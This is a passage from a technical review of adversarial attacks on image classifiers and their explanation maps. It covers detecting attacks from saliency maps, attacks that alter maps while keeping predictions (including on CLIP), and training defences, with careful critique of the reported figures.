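If attacks leave traces in explanations, a program might detect the attacks from those traces. In *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Saito and Wang (2020) computed pixel scores for the predicted class with a version of integrated gradients, and trained simple detectors to separate clean images from attacked ones. On ImageNet, a random forest was right at least 99.8% of the time. All the attacks came from one family, the basic iterative method, which is closely related to PGD.

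The scores tended to be smaller on attacked images, and Saito and Wang suggest that networks can't supply enough evidence for such predictions. Their own example makes this doubtful, because the network predicted "African elephant" on the clean image with 99.00% confidence and "ping-pong ball" on the attacked one with 99.21%. Integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the image and its output on a baseline, so if the output was the probability, the two totals should have been nearly equal. Smaller individual scores would then mean that less positive and negative evidence cancelled out. Saito and Wang also did not test a detector trained directly on the pixels, so the explanations may have added nothing to what a detector could learn from the noise itself.

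In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) used explanations for every class. Their *SHAP signature* consists of estimated Shapley values, for each class, of the units that feed the network's last layer. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had 64 such units and ten classes, so each signature had 640 numbers. They trained a second network to tell the signatures of attacked images from those of clean ones.

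In one example, an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat. The attacked car's signature kept two of the five distinctive rows found in the signatures of normal cars, and it also shared part of a pattern found in those of normal cats. Fidel and colleagues speculate that the remaining rows belong to robust features, such as wheels, and the lost ones to patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change can destroy. This is the clearest example here of what maps for several classes can add, because someone who looked only at the values for "cat" would miss the remaining evidence for "car".

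They measured detection by the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector reached 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When the researchers left one kind of attack out of the training data and tested on it, the overall results were almost the same, at 0.965 and 0.973.

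This is good evidence that the detector generalises across known attacks, but it doesn't show that the explanations were necessary. The 640 numbers are all computed from the activations of 64 units, so they can't contain information about the image that those activations lack. A detector trained on the activations alone might have done as well. Fidel and colleagues also left attacks by someone who knows about the detector to future work. They note that such an attack isn't trivial, because the standard SHAP calculation gives the attacker no gradient. However, if the last layer is linear, a unit's exact Shapley value for a logit is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation, which does have a gradient.

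### The ratio of positive to negative evidence

Su and Luo propose a much simpler signal, which needs no trained detector. They take the signed map that BiCAM produces and divide its total positive score by its total negative score:

$$\text{PNR}=\frac{\sum_i\max(0,M_i)}{\sum_i\max(0,-M_i)+\epsilon}$$

As before, $M_i$ is the score of patch $i$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. They hypothesize that positive and negative evidence balance in a regular way on clean images, and that an attack disturbs this balance. They tested this on VOC photographs containing at least two object classes.

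| Attack | Average rise in the ratio | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.781 |
| C&W | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.842 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.764 |

The detection score is the ratio on the attacked image minus the ratio on its clean original. A deployed detector could not compute this score, because it receives one image without the original. If it had the original, it could detect the attack by comparing pixels and would need no explanation.

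Using the difference can make detection look much easier than it is. Suppose three clean photographs have ratios of 1, 2 and 4, and an attack raises each by 0.6. Every attacked photograph then has a difference of 0.6 and every clean one a difference of zero, so the AUROC is 1. But a detector that uses only the ratios must separate 1.6, 2.6 and 4.6 from 1, 2 and 4. The attacked photograph has the higher ratio in six of the nine pairs of attacked and clean photographs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

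The published figures are also hard to reconcile with this definition. If every clean image scores zero, the AUROC is the share of attacks that raise the ratio (counting ties as half), which would be about 78% for PGD. But an average rise of 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.31 would put that share at about 97% if the rises followed a bell curve, and the same calculation gives about 98% for C&W and 96% for MI-FGSM. The distributions may be very uneven, or Su and Luo may have calculated the AUROC from the ratios themselves, which would make it a fairer estimate of real performance, although they write that they used the differences.

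An average AUROC of about 0.80 would be modest even if it did come from single images. A clean image would look more suspicious than an attacked one about one time in five. Fidel and colleagues did much better, although on small images and with a detector trained on attacks.

Su and Luo don't state which class the maps explain after the attack, or how large the changes to the images were. The class matters because PGD is designed to strengthen the evidence for the attacker's class, so a higher ratio for that class would be expected. The ratio may also be high on a clean photograph that the network classifies very confidently. If so, it would partly measure confidence, which is available without a map. A higher ratio for the true class would be more interesting, because the attack had made the network stop predicting that class.

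They acknowledge that they did not compare the ratio with dedicated detectors or test it against an attacker who knows about it. Because BiCAM's maps are quick to compute, such an attacker could add a term to the PGD loss that penalises unusual ratios, and search for an image that the network misclassifies but whose map has a normal balance of positive and negative evidence.

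## Can an attacker change the maps and leave the prediction alone?

An attacker can change the map of the predicted class without changing the prediction. Researchers have done this repeatedly, using changes to the image that people can barely see. Hardly anyone has tested such attacks on the map of an unpredicted class, where an attacker should have more freedom.

### Why a map can turn while the score stands still

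Ghorbani, Abid and Zou introduced these attacks in 2019, and Dombrowski and colleagues published *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* the same year. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) reports that this early work attributed the vulnerability to the jagged geometry of complex networks. The slopes that a gradient map records can change a great deal where the score hardly changes.

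Suppose a pixel with brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 contributes $0.01\sin(800x)$ to the dog logit. The contribution never exceeds 0.01, but its slope is 8 at $x=0$ and −8 at $x=1/255$, one brightness level higher. Raising the brightness by that one level would flip the pixel from strong support to strong opposition in a gradient map, but would barely change the logit.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit on this effect for a network with a single layer, $f(x)=H(w^Tx)$:

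$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le\sup_z|H''(z)|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The second derivative $H''$ measures curvature. It reaches 6,400 in the example. In a linear classifier it is zero, so the gradient map never changes. The score of a ReLU network consists of linear pieces that join at edges without a jump in the score. The gradient is constant on each piece but jumps at the edges, so an attacker can change the map by pushing the image across some of these edges.

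The new gradient map still gives the correct slope, but hiding the pixel would hardly change the logit before or after the attack.

### What the attacker wants to change

Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, sorts attacks by what happens to the prediction and the map.

| Attack | Prediction | Map | Possible purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | Same | Changed | Making a correct diagnosis look baseless |
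| Explanation-preserving | Changed | Same | Hiding an attack on the prediction |
| Dual | Changed | Changed | Giving a wrong prediction a convincing reason |

The dual attack can deceive experts who would reject a wrong answer given without an explanation. Vadillo and colleagues point out that an explanation may persuade an expert that a misclassification is correct.

Attackers also differ in the map they want. Some want a fixed picture, such as a square, and others want any map unlike the original. Some apply a rule to the original map, such as swapping the maps of two classes. Noppel credits this swap to Heo, Joo and Moon (2019). It comes closest to an attack on maps for unpredicted classes, but it changes the network rather than the image.

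### What an unchanged prediction leaves open

In the three-patch photograph, an attacker can change the evidence for a losing class without changing the prediction. The table gives the exact logit maps for head, body and grass after two such attacks.

| Attack | Dog map | Cat map | Car map | Dog probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | −1, −1, 1 | 0.879 |
| Head and body each add 1.5 to car | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.844 |
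| Grass adds 5 to every logit | 3, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 | −1, −1, 6 | 0.879 |

In the second row, the animal becomes evidence for "car". The car logit rises by 3, but the car probability rises only from 0.002 to 0.042, so someone monitoring the prediction would probably notice nothing. In the last row, the grass becomes the strongest evidence in all three maps, but every probability stays the same because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output.

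All these maps are correct, because the attacks changed the logits. A deceptive attack on the car map would change the map without changing the car logit or how that logit responds when each patch is hidden. To tell the two kinds of attack apart, a tester has to record the score of the explained class. Most of the studies that follow record only the predicted class.

### Fooling the classifier and the map together

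Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built a joint attack on the classifier and its explanation. With $t$ for the attacker's class, $g(x)$ for the map and $m$ for the map the attacker wants, the attack minimises

$$-\log P_t(x)+\lambda\,\lVert g(x)-m\rVert^2$$

while keeping every pixel within a small distance of its original value. In the main experiments, $m$ was the map of the clean image, so the attack changed the prediction and tried to preserve the map.

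To change a gradient map in a chosen way, the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the abrupt step in ReLU's gradient with a smooth curve while searching for the adversarial input.

The attack was tested on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each of two networks. It targeted four explanation methods: gradient maps; CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM; MASK, which searches for a small region that lowers the score when replaced with noise; and RTS, which trains a second network to produce masks. The attack produced the chosen wrong class at least 96% of the time, with an average confidence of at least 0.98.

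The table shows the average distance per pixel between the clean and attacked maps on ResNet-50, where zero means identical maps.

| Attack designed to fool | Gradient map | CAM map | MASK map | RTS map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only (PGD) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Classifier and gradient | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Classifier and CAM | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Classifier and MASK | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
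| Classifier and RTS | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Each attack preserved the map it was designed for but usually not the others. Showing several kinds of map could therefore expose an attack, although Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could search for an input that preserves all of them. They did evade one existing detector, which smooths the image and checks whether the prediction changes. It caught about 99% of the original attacks on MASK and RTS, but only 17% on MASK and 3% on RTS after they adapted the attacks to it.

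Each map explained the class the network predicted for that version of the photograph. A small distance therefore means that the attacked photograph's map for, say, "cat" resembles the clean photograph's map for "dog". Both maps could be accurate, as in the earlier attack that added evidence for cat to the dog's head and body.

In a further experiment, the attack aimed for a random wrong class and a map showing a random rectangle or circle unrelated to the photograph. It still produced the chosen class at least 99% of the time. With CAM, the average distance was 0.04 from the target shape and 0.50 from the clean map. With gradient maps, the distances were 0.10 and 0.16, so the attack had much less control over the map.

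Zhang and colleagues conclude that explanations are only partly aligned with the classifier. The CAM result doesn't fully establish this, because on ResNet-50 both a CAM map and a Grad-CAM map before its final ReLU divide up the logit itself. If the map shows a rectangle, the evidence in that layer may really have moved there. Hiding the rectangle and rerunning the classifier would have tested this.

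They also prove a limit for integrated gradients. If the scores for a class add up to the rise in its probability from the clean image to the attacked one, their absolute values must add up to at least that rise. The limit applies when the explained class stays the same, whereas in the experiments it changes. With a fixed blank baseline, the scores for the attacker's class must go from a total of about 0 to about 1 when its probability does, so the map can't stay the same. Someone with the clean image could therefore compare the two images' maps for the attacker's class, as long as the software didn't rescale them. Zhang and colleagues did not try this comparison.

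### Borrowing pixels from the runner-up

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still use the classifier's second choice. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, describe an attack that needs only the predictions and explanations a system returns. For a photograph of a dog whose second-ranked class is "cat", it works as follows:

1. Find a photograph that the network classifies as a cat with very high confidence.
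2. Compute that photograph's map and select the colour values with the highest positive scores.
3. Blend those values faintly into the same positions in the dog photograph.

The blending formula is $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\bar{x}$, where $x$ is a value in the dog photograph and $\bar{x}$ is the corresponding value in the cat photograph. On CIFAR-10, blending in values from the second-ranked class changed the maps at least as much as blending in values from any other class.

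On ImageNet, Pesce and colleagues compared the attack with random noise. They measured the total absolute change in the map as a percentage of the original map's total absolute value, so replacing a map with a blank one would be a 100% change. The table gives results for DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images, with $\alpha=0.06$.

| Network | Share of positive values borrowed | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
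|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 39.8% | 41.2% | 1.72% | 0.65% |
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 3.18% | 1.30% |
| ViT-B16 | 5% | 87.1% | 43.0% | 1.80% | 0.32% |
| ViT-B16 | 20% | 129.3% | 68.7% | 3.27% | 0.68% |

On the transformer, the attack changed the map about twice as much as noise at the same setting. On ResNet-18, noise changed the map slightly more when the attack borrowed few values. The attack also changed the confidence more than noise did, and its advantage shrinks when the two are compared at similar changes in confidence. In one pair of settings on the transformer, the attack changed the map by 105.8% and the confidence by 1.88%, while stronger noise changed them by 108.1% and 1.84%. The stronger noise may be easier to see than the attack. But the results are better evidence that these maps are fragile than that pixels from the runner-up are especially harmful.

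Pesce and colleagues explained only the predicted class, and we can't tell from their average confidence changes how often the label changed. They left tasks that produce one map per class to future work. The map for "cat" would probably change too, since the attack adds fragments that the network associates with cats. If those fragments raised the cat logit, a cat map that marked them would be correct.

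### Moving the maps of a vision-language model

CLIP is a network that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. It classifies an image by finding the most similar text, so any phrase can serve as a class. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked a common kind of CLIP map that shows how similar each patch of the image is to a text.

The X-Shift attack moves the patch tokens towards a text such as "ground" while keeping the prediction at a class such as "bench". CLIP's prediction comes from the class token and the similarity map comes from the patch tokens, so an attack can change the map without changing the prediction. This is a weakness of similarity maps in particular. The study also shows changes in Score-CAM, RISE and gradient-based maps, but only through pictures, and those maps were diffuse even on clean images.

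The table gives the overlap between the lists of highest-ranked patches before and after the attack on three versions of CLIP. The overlap is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so a lower value means a larger change.

| Images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.487 | 0.450 | 0.551 |
| Flickr30k | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.727 |
| COCO | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.583 |

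The effect was substantial on ImageNet, where an overlap of 0.450 means that 62% of the top patches stayed on the list. It was small on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, where an overlap of 0.867 means that 93% stayed. The study did not compare these effects with those of random noise of the same size.

The evidence that the predictions stayed the same is also weak. Babadi and Karimipour report that no class probability changed by more than 0.004 on average, but they don't say how many labels changed in these tests. In a separate comparison, ordinary attacks changed the predicted label even though the largest change in any probability was at most 0.0061, and in some cases only 0.0014. The probabilities may have been nearly equal to begin with. The study's formula applies the softmax directly to similarities between −1 and 1, so no class can be more than about 7.4 times as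 probable as another.

In a test of the attack's components, the overlap was 0.786 for the full attack, 0.818 with only the main map-changing term, and 0.724 without that term. A lower overlap means the maps changed more, so the paper's conclusion that the main term drives the change is backwards. The version without that term still had another that pulled patches towards the attacker's text, which may explain why it changed the maps.

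It is unclear which class these overlaps concern. The definition refers to the map for "a target concept", which suggests the attacker's text, but the discussion describes attention moving away from the predicted object. If the maps are for the attacker's text, the overlaps are rare measurements of maps for an unpredicted class. But if the attack has made some patches more similar to "ground", a map for "ground" that highlights those patches correctly shows that similarity.

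### Training networks to have steadier maps

*Adversarial training* trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels. This makes predictions harder to change. It also makes the network less sensitive to small changes in the image, which might make the gradient maps more stable. Bhusal and colleagues tested this and found a trade-off.

They distinguish two kinds of stability. *Input-side stability* is how little a map changes when someone adds noise to the image. *Output-side stability* compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output, so it is poor if the map changes a lot while the logits barely change. They also measured how strongly each map concentrated on a few pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

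To improve output-side stability, they added a smoothing step near the start of the network. It blurs each channel $A$ with a Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the original:

$$A+\text{Conv}_{1\times1}(G_\sigma(A))$$

This dampens abrupt changes between neighbouring cells, which should reduce the curvature that makes gradients change sharply. The table gives results for plain gradient maps. Lower scores are better for output-side stability.

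| Images | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Concentration | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Output-side score | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Concentration | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Output-side score | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Concentration | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette | Output-side score | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

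Adversarial training made the maps sparser and steadier under noise, but worsened the output-side score on all three datasets. Smoothing reversed much of that drop on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and ImageNette, but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training still gave the best output-side score on all three.

An output-side score divides the change in the map by the change in the output, so it can worsen even when the map becomes steadier. Suppose noise changes a map by 10% and the output by 5%, a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 6% and 2%, the ratio rises to 3. Since adversarial training aims to hold the output steady, smaller output changes may account for some of the reported deterioration.

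On ImageNette, the defence reduced accuracy on clean images from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with smoothing. In a study, 65 graduate students rated the smoothed maps as the most informative and trustworthy, which is evidence of plausibility. Bhusal and colleagues tested the maps' stability with random noise, so these results don't establish how well the maps would withstand a deliberate attack.

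They also explained only the logit of the predicted class. Standard adversarial training minimises $-\log P_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and this loss depends on the other logits only through the sum of their exponentials. If an attack on the three-patch photograph swapped the cat and car logits, dog's probability and the loss would stay the same. Standard adversarial training therefore does not directly train the network to keep the evidence for each losing class steady.

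### When should a map stay the same?

A defender also has to decide which changes to a map count as a failure. Noppel arranges the possible requirements in a hierarchy, from strict to weak. With $F$ for the predicted class and $h$ for the map, one common requirement is

$$d(x,\tilde{x})\le\epsilon\ \text{ and }\ F(x)=F(\tilde{x})\ \Rightarrow\ d\bigl(h(x),\gamma h(\tilde{x})\bigr)\le\delta$$

for some positive number $\gamma$. In words, two similar images with the same predicted class must have similar maps, ignoring overall scale.

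A stricter version replaces the fixed limit $\delta$ with $K\,d(x,\tilde{x})$, so a smaller change to the image permits only a smaller change to the map. If $K$ is 10 and the images differ by at most 0.03, the maps can differ by at most 0.3. The requirement also becomes stricter if it applies even when the predicted class changes. At the extreme, all images with the same predicted class would need identical maps, which would make the maps useless.

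In a ReLU network, a defender can calculate how far an image can move without leaving the region where the network is linear. A plain gradient map can't change within that distance. Another approach averages over many noisy copies of the image and guarantees, with high probability, that a minimum share of the top-ranked features will stay the same. Noppel lists extending these guarantees beyond gradient-based methods as an open problem.

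No single requirement stops every attacker. The requirement above doesn't restrict attacks that change the predicted class. Requiring similar maps for those attacks too would help an attacker who wants a wrong prediction with a normal-looking map. Requiring the map to change whenever the prediction does would stop that attacker, but help one who wants both to change. Zhang and colleagues took this second approach, training RTS to produce different maps for clean and attacked images. After this training, the attack could no longer reproduce the clean maps, and maps of clean images hardly changed.

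Part of the dilemma comes from comparing a map for "dog" with a map for "cat" after the prediction has changed. If both maps explain the same class, we can hide the same patch in both photographs to see whether the patch's score in the map should have changed. This works whichever class the network predicts.
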